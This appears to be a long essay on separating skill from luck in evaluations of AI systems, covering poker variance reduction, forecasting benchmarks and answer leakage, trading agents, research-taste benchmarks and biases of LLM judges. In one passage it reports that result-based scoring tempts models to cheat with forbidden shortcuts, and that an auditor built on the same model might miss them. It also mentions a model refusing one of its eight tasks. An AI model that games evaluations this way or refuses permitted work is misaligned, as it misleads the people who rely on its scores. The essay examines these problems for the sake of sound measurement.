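Correcting for luck can reverse a result. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that the poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in a 10,000-hand experiment against human professionals, but AIVAT showed that it was better than they were. They also used the Pluribus hands to show how someone could abuse AIVAT. By tuning a value function after seeing the hands, they made every player appear to win more than two big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other value functions, they produced overwhelming statistical evidence that Pluribus had won, and equally strong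 evidence that it had lost. AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the data.

### Stopping a match early

Large language models (LLMs) also play poker, and each hand costs $0.07 to $0.30 in computing. At those prices, 154,000 hands would cost about $11,000 to $46,000, so evaluators have a reason to stop as soon as they have a clear winner. But if they keep checking an ordinary 95% interval, each check is another chance to mistake luck for skill. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *AV-AIVAT* that stopping at the first favourable check produced false positives 61% of the time in a simulated leaderboard where the players had no real advantage.

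Their method, published in August 2026, combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed so that all of them contain the true average with 95% probability. An evaluator can then check after every hand and stop at any time. The method makes several assumptions:

- The hands are independent, and the same agent plays the same opponent throughout.
- The evaluator knows the exact probabilities behind every card or choice that the method corrects.
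- The evaluator decides whether to correct a card or choice before seeing it.
- The value function may learn during the match, but only from earlier hands, so no hand affects its own correction.

Li and colleagues tested AIVAT on 71,439 hands played by 15 versions of LLM agents. It reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Measuring an agent's winnings to within one big blind a hand took 74 times as many hands without AIVAT.

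The factor of 74 comes from an approximate confidence sequence, which is guaranteed to work only as the number of hands becomes very large. On the corrected results, it gave false positives 12.43% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A stricter confidence sequence nearly eliminated false positives (0.01%) but cut the saving in hands from a factor of 74 to 1.37.

The stricter interval has to allow for the largest possible result, however rare it is. Its half-width can never be less than

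4*B* × ln(2/α) ÷ *t*

where *B* is the largest possible gain or loss, α is the permitted error rate and *t* is the number of hands. With *B* at 200 big blinds and α at 5%, the evaluator needs at least 2,950 hands to reach a precision of one big blind, even if AIVAT removes all the luck. Moreover, 200 is the limit on actual winnings in these games, and Li and colleagues could not prove that corrected winnings stay within it. They proved a limit only for Leduc hold'em.

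A precision of one big blind a hand is also coarse, since poker players consider a tenth of that an immense win rate. The corrected results reached a precision of half a big blind after a median of 56.5 hands, while the uncorrected ones never reached it in the 4,000 to 5,000 hands available. The correction is enough to identify a very weak agent quickly, but separating two good players would still take thousands of hands.

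### Scoring probabilities honestly

Nobody knows the true probability of an election result or a missile test, so an evaluator cannot correct a forecast for luck the way AIVAT corrects a poker hand. Evaluators usually ask instead for probabilities on many questions and score them all with the same rule. Chang and colleagues used the Brier score, where lower is better, in their forecasting tournament. Under this rule, a 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not.

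The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, the table compares the Brier score with a rule that adds up the gaps between forecast and outcome without squaring them.

| Reported chance | Expected Brier score | Expected sum of plain gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
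| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the plain rule, the forecaster should pretend to be certain. Squaring makes large errors disproportionately expensive, so exaggeration no longer pays. If *p* is the true probability and *q* is the reported one, the expected Brier score is

2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability. The second comes from uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can avoid. A perfect forecaster still averages 0.42 on events with a 70% chance but scores close to zero on events that are nearly certain. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

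### AI against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus makes such a comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Its score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

which is negative when the professionals do better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average for each season.

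| Season | Bots' average score | Did the professionals win with statistical significance? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the difference between giving the actual result of a yes-or-no question a 50% chance and giving it 50.13%. The *p* value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be ahead by several points. Confirming a one-point lead would take about 40 times as many questions. But a professional lead as large as the 20 points of mid-2025 is no longer plausible.

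Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the team considerably worse. Choosing the ten best bots could have favoured lucky ones. In the spring round, Metaculus avoided this by choosing them based on their performance on questions that the professionals did not answer.

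AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, in the first win for an AI system (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). On 20 August, bots were in first, fourth and fifth place, and people were second and third (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought that AI systems could not compete with the best human forecasters.

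First place in a large field takes luck as well as skill, so one win is weaker evidence than the team comparison. Contests that reward rank also weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides, because someone trying to overtake the leader may have a better chance if they exaggerate their forecasts.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He thought it still unclear how well this success would carry over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result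 would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news does not justify it. In its example, superforecasters hardly changed their forecast about the US central bank and turned out to be right. That is a single result, and Good Judgment acknowledges that its comparisons for clients also rest on a small sample. The objection is more serious than the evidence offered for it, because a system that copies a market price can score as well as the market without adding any information. That score would not show that the system could forecast an event for which no market exists.

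### When the answers leak into the test

Live forecasts can take months to resolve, so developers often backtest AI systems, which means testing them on past questions and telling them to answer as if they did not know what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warned that such tests can leak the answers.

The simplest leak occurs when a model's training data include news from after the event. A search tool can also reveal the result, because websites update old pages without changing the date at the top. Even the choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, including whether a minister will resign before 2030. The answer to that one must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2030.

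A model with leaked information can predict the result, unlike a person with hindsight bias, so its score looks like skill. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is unlikely to work reliably, since Fischhoff's readers were told to do the same and could not.

Leaks can also be subtler than having the answers in the training data. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, checked Claude Opus 5 for foreknowledge after it did well on the company's test of past questions. Most of its wins came from correctly predicting that something would not happen by a deadline, which FutureSearch took as a sign of good research. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on later news would have made the same correct predictions. The company's other check is more informative. It sampled the model's searches and found no terms that had become relevant only after the date of the forecast. FutureSearch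 still could not rule out that more recent training had helped the model to search better, even if the training data contained none of the answers. The models on its leaderboard had training data ending between June 2025 and May 2026.

Live questions avoid these problems. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compared four models and a bookmaker on all 104 matches of the tournament. No model could have read the results, because the matches had not yet taken place. But 104 matches is a small sample. If a model picks the right result in half of them, its success rate has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way.

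Questions that depend on the same events make the sample even smaller in effect. If *n* questions have results with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions in ten groups of ten, and the questions in each group all depend partly on one election, with a correlation of 0.5. Each group is worth only 10 ÷ 5.5, or 1.8 independent questions, so the whole test is worth about 18. The margin of error is then more than twice as wide as it appears. A forecaster who happened to be right about a few elections could look excellent on dozens of questions.

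### Forty-two days of trading

Trading has all of these difficulties. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran a live trading test from 3 August to 30 September 2026. Before the market opened each day, AI agents chose whether to buy, sell or hold shares in Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia, using only information that was public by the previous day's close. Because the test was live, the agents could not have seen the outcomes in advance, but it produced only 42 trading days of results.

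Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return (the return above that of a safe investment) divided by the standard deviation of returns. A trader with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, needs almost four years before the average excess return is expected to be 1.96 standard errors above zero. After 42 days, about a sixth of a trading year, the expected figure is only 0.4 standard errors. A record this short needs the kind of shrinkage that Easterly and Pennings applied to national leaders.

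Trading four shares gives each agent 168 decisions, but the prices of large technology companies tend to move together. If their correlation is 0.6 and an agent bets the same way on all four, the 168 results provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent ones. Subtracting the return from simply buying and holding the shares removes some of the luck that comes from the whole market. This correction is less exact than AIVAT's, which uses the known odds of every card, because nobody knows what return to expect from the market.

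The winner of a contest is also likely to have been lucky. *Herculean* compares 30 combinations of an AI model and the software around it. Among 30 independent traders with no skill, the best would typically finish 42 days with an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 5, and there is a 79% probability that at least one would appear to beat chance at the 5% significance level. Agents that use the same models and trade the same stocks will have more similar results, so the best record will be less extreme. But a lucky bet on the whole market could raise the returns of many of them together.

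Peng and colleagues found that the agents' rankings in trading, hedging, market research and auditing had little in common, and concluded that success in one kind of financial work does little to predict success in the others. That may be true, but luck in the trading and hedging results would also make the rankings differ, even if one agent were better at everything. Luck is less of a concern in auditing, where the agents checked company accounts and their answers were either right or wrong. Agents using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, ranged from 15.92% to 46.77% accuracy there, a far wider gap than chance would explain across 67 cases.

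### Good discipline and lucky profits

A longer record helps less if the trades overlap. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied 2,627 cryptocurrency trades that four AI agents made over six and a half months. All the researchers work for Hygentra, which runs the agents. Only 18% of the trades involved real orders, and the rest were simulated using live prices.

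The most successful agent earned an average of 0.836% per trade over 178 trades. Its average gains and losses imply a standard deviation of at least 4.6 percentage points. If the trades were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points, and the profit would be just distinguishable from luck. But the agent typically held a position for more than two days and could hold five at once, so one market move could decide several trades. About three-quarters of the trades were bets on falling prices, in a period when the market fell by 29% and then recovered. If the 178 trades are equivalent to fewer than about 120 independent ones, the profit can no longer be distinguished from luck. This agent was also the best of four, which makes a lucky result more likely.

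Survivorship bias is a related problem. A company that runs many agents and closes the unsuccessful ones can publish an impressive record even if none of them has any skill. Naja and colleagues report that Hygentra retired none of the four agents during the study, so this problem does not arise for the period they covered.

They also measured whether the agents followed their own rules, and this evidence depends much less on luck. Each trade had a stop, a price at which the agent had to sell at a loss. Across the four agents, 97.5% of the total loss stayed within these limits, and the one unprofitable agent was disciplined too. An evaluator can therefore tell from a few months of trades whether an agent obeys its limits, long before knowing whether its strategy makes money. But obeying the rules is only part of decision quality, since an agent can follow a bad strategy perfectly.

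### Steady scores and disagreeing judges

Trading results have the advantage that nobody has to judge them. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on financial research, calculations, options and simulated cryptocurrency trading. A formula based on returns, risk and the share of winning trades scored the cryptocurrency section, while LLM judges helped to score the others. To check the scoring, the researchers gave the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to three judges.

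| Section | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding financial facts | 78.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 28.8 |
| Analytical reasoning | 81.7 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 19.0 |
| Options trading | 58.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 6.4 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 47.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 0.3 |

The judges' scores for finding facts differed by almost 29 points, more than the 20-point gap between the best and worst models on the whole benchmark. Gemini gave the highest score for finding facts and GPT-5.2 gave the highest for reasoning, so no judge was consistently the most generous. Judges can also have systematic biases, such as favouring particular models.

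The tasks differ, however, so the table does not show that performance scores are better than judges in general. A formula can calculate a trading return, but some research questions have no single correct answer. Options trading falls between these two cases, because judges could check many of the numbers. To compare performance scores and judges fairly, Yuan and colleagues would have had to score the same task both ways.

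Agreement about a score also doesn't mean that the score reflects skill. Three accountants would agree on a lottery winner's profit, even though it came from luck. In TraderBench, seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 whether or not Yuan and colleagues had distorted the prices to mislead them. These models probably traded very little or just held what they had bought, which keeps a score steady without any skill at handling misleading data.

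The model with the best cryptocurrency score, Google's Gemma3-27B, came tenth of 12 overall. It scored 62.7 on the original prices, but its score fell to 34.2 when Yuan and colleagues added random price changes of about 2% and occasional jumps in trading volume. These small market changes moved the score by 28.5 points, nearly as much as a change of judge did for finding facts. The cryptocurrency section has only six tasks, so the drop could reflect a real weakness or a lucky run on the original prices.

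## AI research judgement: ideas rated before and after they are tried

A trading agent gets a result every day, but a research idea can take months to test, and many sensible ideas fail. Ouchi used the research laboratory as his example of work that managers cannot judge by either its steps or its results. Evaluators of AI systems now have to judge such work, because developers want models to choose research projects as well as carry them out.

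*TastyBench* (2025) defines research taste as the judgement that guides a researcher's open-ended decisions, and divides it into choosing a problem (strategic taste) and choosing how to approach it (tactical taste). AI models do little better than chance at matching experts' preferences, but the best one beats experts when both are judged against experimental results.

### Forty-three ideas, before and after

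In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ideas work. They gave 43 researchers one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and people wrote the other 19. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics and did not know who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

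| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were tried, the ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four scores. The AI ideas also ended up rated lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The difference is significant on most scores if the 181 reviews are treated as independent, but they aren't, because four or five reviewers read each paper.

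Poor execution is unlikely to explain the larger fall. Random assignment should have given both kinds of idea a similar mix of researchers. Reviewers gave both groups 3.58 out of 5 for code quality and scored them almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas). Researchers did spend about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, perhaps because they made less effort or reached a dead end sooner.

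Changes to the ideas also explain little of the larger drop in AI ideas' scores. Researchers could alter experimental details but not the central method, and they made about three changes per project for both AI and human ideas. Six AI ideas had called for people, such as native speakers, to assess a model's output, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Without those six projects, AI ideas lost 1.38 points more than human ideas on the overall score, compared with 1.35 when Si and colleagues included them.

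Reviewers also became stricter. Before an idea was tried, they often assumed that the method would work, and afterwards they criticised weak comparisons, high costs and disappointing results. The same reviewers judged the human ideas, which lost only 0.63 points overall, so a general rise in standards cannot explain the 1.98 points that AI ideas lost. Much of that fall probably occurred because the AI ideas had sounded better than they were.

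But outcome bias may have contributed. The novelty scores of AI ideas fell by 1.05 points, even though an experiment's result cannot make an idea less original. Ideas that lost more points for effectiveness also tended to lose more for novelty (a correlation of 0.43), which is consistent with a halo effect. However, the finished papers may also have made it easier for reviewers to notice that an idea resembled earlier work. The study cannot separate these explanations because every reviewer of a finished project saw its results. It could have separated them by having a second group review the same papers without the results.

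### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

AI safety researchers often can't wait for a result before judging a proposal, because some proposals concern the risks of systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used experts' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to questions such as why a defence that does well in tests lets new attacks through after release. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

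Most of the resulting preferences were close to random. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers who were not in the same discussion. They agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The final benchmark has 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these.

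Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. This is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would still reach 60% about two times in five. More encouragingly, Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats, and the other 18 all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

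Models tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models apparently could not search the web.

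### What expert labels can certify

Agreement of 77% means that the experts were responding to something that other researchers like them could also see. How often they were right depends on whether they made the same mistakes. If two experts are each right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If the researchers' errors were independent, agreement of 77% would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match their choices only 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% would correspond to being right about 64% of the time. But experts who share a false belief can agree 77% of the time and be right no more often than chance, just as historians can agree on a ranking because they have read the same books. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may well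 share beliefs.

In the recorded discussions, about 23% of the disagreements came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could resolve many of these. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighted a proposal's importance, novelty and tractability (how feasible progress is) differently, which no experiment can settle on its own. In 17% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal.

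Expert labels can therefore show whether a model could stand in for a certain group of reviewers, but not whether it judges better than they do, because every disagreement with them counts as an error. If a model consistently prefers proposals that the experts reject, the labels cannot show whether the model or the experts are right.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used later publications as the standard. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. This avoids relying on ten people's opinions, but it rewards a model for anticipating what researchers will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would lower its score.

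### Scoring choices by their results

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran the experiments. Their eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts, and each produces a numerical score. The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It cannot write or run code, so it describes each experiment to a separate agent, the Coder, which does the programming and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a chip for AI work, or after 120 hours in total.

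The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that writes its own code can get a better result through better programming, even if it chooses worse experiments. When everyone uses the same Coder, differences in results should come from the Researchers' choices or from luck. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task to reduce the effect of luck. Twenty-four human experts also used this Coder, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell it whether it was working for a person or a model.

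The separation is imperfect because a Researcher who writes clearer instructions may get better code, and the Coder may fill in a vague plan with its own ideas. Claude Opus 5.5, the best Researcher, might also communicate unusually well with a Coder from the same model family.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing the experiments need:

compute multiplier = computing the best expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing the model needs to reach it

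The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with a score of 50 after 40 hours and the model reaches 50 after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to needing about 17 hours where the best expert needs 40. This doesn't mean its final results were 2.3 times as good. The measure also leaves out the computing the model uses for reasoning, although its runs still cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

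The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are so few tasks (Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight). The comparison somewhat favours the experts, since their figure comes from the best of at least two people on each task, who may have been lucky, while each model's figure averages all its runs. The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Their compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

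Scoring models on results also gives them an incentive to cheat. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every run for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the data set aside for checking progress, and they confirmed its findings by hand. The auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5 or the other leading models. But the auditor was built on Opus 5.5, so it could have missed shortcuts that Opus 5.5 does not classify as cheating.

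These results are compatible with the poor scores on safety proposals because the tasks differed. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem with quick, measurable feedback, whereas Baig and colleagues' experts also considered whether a problem was worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

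### Do ratings and results measure the same thing?

If ratings before execution measure what reviewers later see in the finished work, ideas rated highly before execution should usually be rated highly afterwards. In Si and colleagues' data, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Both are close to zero, but the samples are so small that the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and almost 0.6 for human ones.

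Disagreement among reviewers would also weaken the correlation, even if both sets of ratings measured the same quality:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Suppose any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2. The average of four reviews then has a reliability of 0.5, by the same formula as for the presidential surveys. If both sets of ratings had that reliability, a perfect true correlation between them would appear as only 0.5.

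Another possibility is that a written idea contains little information about whether it will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks, using experimental results rather than experts to determine the correct answers. Models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. However, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) concludes that models can learn the task from pairs with known winners, and that small trained models do at least as well as frontier models. If so, written ideas do contain clues that untrained judges miss.

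Someone who could always predict which of two research ideas would get better results could still misjudge which was more worth trying. A project with a 20% chance of a breakthrough can be a better bet than one with a 90% chance of a small improvement, although it will usually do worse when their results are compared. An idea can therefore deserve a high rating even if it will probably fail.

A study could compare how people rate ideas before and after they are tried. Raters would first estimate separately the chance that each idea will work and how valuable success would be. Researchers would then try a random selection of the ideas, including some with low ratings, because testing only the favourites would not show whether raters could tell good ideas from bad. Two teams would work independently on each idea, so that differences between their results would show how much depended on execution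 and luck. One group of reviewers would then judge the ideas with the results in view, and another without them. Researchers could score the estimated chances with the Brier rule and compare the judgements of value with the size of the successes.

Such a study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.3. With two teams per idea and 103 hours per project, that is about 17,500 hours of work.

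AI agents could reduce the cost. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) applies part of this design to decisions in the middle of long tasks. Judges see the work so far and two possible next steps, and a separate check compares how the two continuations ended. With only one continuation of each step, the better choice can still lose by bad luck.

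## Scoring AI answers: the effect of model names, raters' politics and known results

Many AI answers, such as an explanation or a piece of advice, have no measurable result, so developers ask people or an LLM judge which of two answers is better. Like historians who rank presidents, these judges may wrongly give credit for a famous name, a political view they share or a result they already know. In recent tests, famous names hardly affected most of the newest LLM judges, but recorded results strongly affected some models.

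### Famous names

CALM, a set of bias tests for LLM judges that Jiayi Ye and colleagues published in 2025, includes a reputation test called "compassion fade", which replaces the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of AI models and checks whether the judge's choice changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran this test on newer judges with 439 pairs of answers. They always gave the worse answer the name of a strong model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer the name of an old one, such as Llama-2-7B. They instructed the judges not to favour certain names.

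A judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that occurred on repetition.

| Judge | Verdicts changed beyond chance, per 100 | Net shift towards the strong model's name, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | +2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | +1 |
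| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | +1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | −3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | +10 |

A halo effect should move verdicts towards the famous name. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed many of its verdicts, but almost as many moved towards the old model as towards the strong one. Of the five LLM judges from 2026, only Claude Haiku 5.5 clearly shifted towards the famous name. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight shifted towards the strong model's name, by a net 1 to 13 points.

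If two answers look equally good, knowing that a stronger model wrote one of them is evidence that it is better, just as a good result is evidence of a good decision when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew. The decision models' behaviour is partly consistent with using cues as evidence in this way. Across most of CALM's cues, they reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those above 90%. Still, a developer comparing models needs scores that do not depend on the models' reputations.

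### A leaderboard that hides the names

Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking of AI models, hides the models' names from voters. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4. Some of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

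The highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one, and the two sides disagree about how much this matters. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned rebuttal apparently from the Arena's operator, disputes a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which testing 20 variants added 100 points to a model's score. It argues that the result depended entirely on how much random variation they had assumed. In its own simulation, 50 identical variants received almost the same score.

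A rough calculation supports the rebuttal. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests against the other model. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about

347 ÷ √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 20 identical variants would score about 12 points too high. Luck alone could add 100 points only if each variant had about 40 votes.

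But real variants differ, so a company with 27 attempts can find the variant that voters like best, even if it is no better at anything else. The operator replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the company can still choose which variant to release and keep the other scores secret. Collecting new votes after the company has chosen would remove the luck but not the advantage of having more attempts. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private variants.

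LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes the claim that open models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, putting the figure at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the Arena's data and that models with downloadable weights received another 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

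### Democrats and Republicans on the same answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied how Americans perceive the political slant of AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people pairs of answers without the models' names. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

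On 18 of the 30 questions, Democrats and Republicans alike thought nearly all the models leaned left, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works. People saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 questions. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

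Raters from both parties saw the same slant, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain their judgement, just as it could not explain why Republican scholars also rank Franklin Roosevelt highly. The companies' reputations cannot explain it either, because the answers were anonymous. But the raters' agreement does not show that the answers were wrong, because people sometimes see a factual statement as partisan, as the researchers warn.

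When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw them as less slanted. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. But when a question has a clear factual answer, an ambivalent response is worse than a direct one, so the change is not necessarily an improvement.

The study measured perceived slant, so it cannot show how much a rater's politics affects quality scores. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing each rater's quality scores for left-leaning and right-leaning answers, as Rottinghaus and Eady did with presidents.

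### Right answers, bad reasoning

CALM also tests for "fallacy oversight", which means overlooking bad reasoning when the final answer is right. Each test starts with two correct solutions to a maths or science question. GPT-4-Turbo rewrites the better solution so that its reasoning makes no sense but its answer stays the same. A careful judge should then prefer the other solution. After correcting for chance, Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to switch in 35% of cases and the 2026 LLM judges in 2% to 10%. The flaws were easy to spot (one rewritten solution, for example, used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen), so a low failure rate does not show that a judge would notice a subtle mistake.

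Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that fallacy oversight is an error of ability rather than a bias, because the judge has failed to assess the quality of the answer. The test cannot settle this, since a judge may have missed the flaw, or may have detected it but not penalized it because the answer was right. Only the second would be outcome bias. A better test would show judges the same faulty method in two versions, one that reaches the right answer and one that does not.

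### Do language models show outcome bias?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Baron and Hershey's surgeon stories on language models. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building "digital twins" that imitate more than 2,000 real people, includes those people's own answers to the bypass story. They rated the decision 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The dataset lists death rates of 8% and 2% in the same order as the good and bad endings. If the 8% rate goes with the success and the 2% rate with the death, people gave the safer operation the lower rating. Researchers could use these answers to check whether the digital twins have the same bias.

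The closest test on language models concerns their own decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used 256 invented tasks, each with a choice between a tool that worked 80% to 93% of the time and one that worked 50% to 70%. In one version, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance, and a language model wrote a lesson from this failure. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

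Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading such a lesson and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note. In both cases, they had the information that the better tool had just failed. The effect of the lesson resembles how the basketball coaches changed a sound line-up after a narrow loss. In the opposite case, where the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no such effect.

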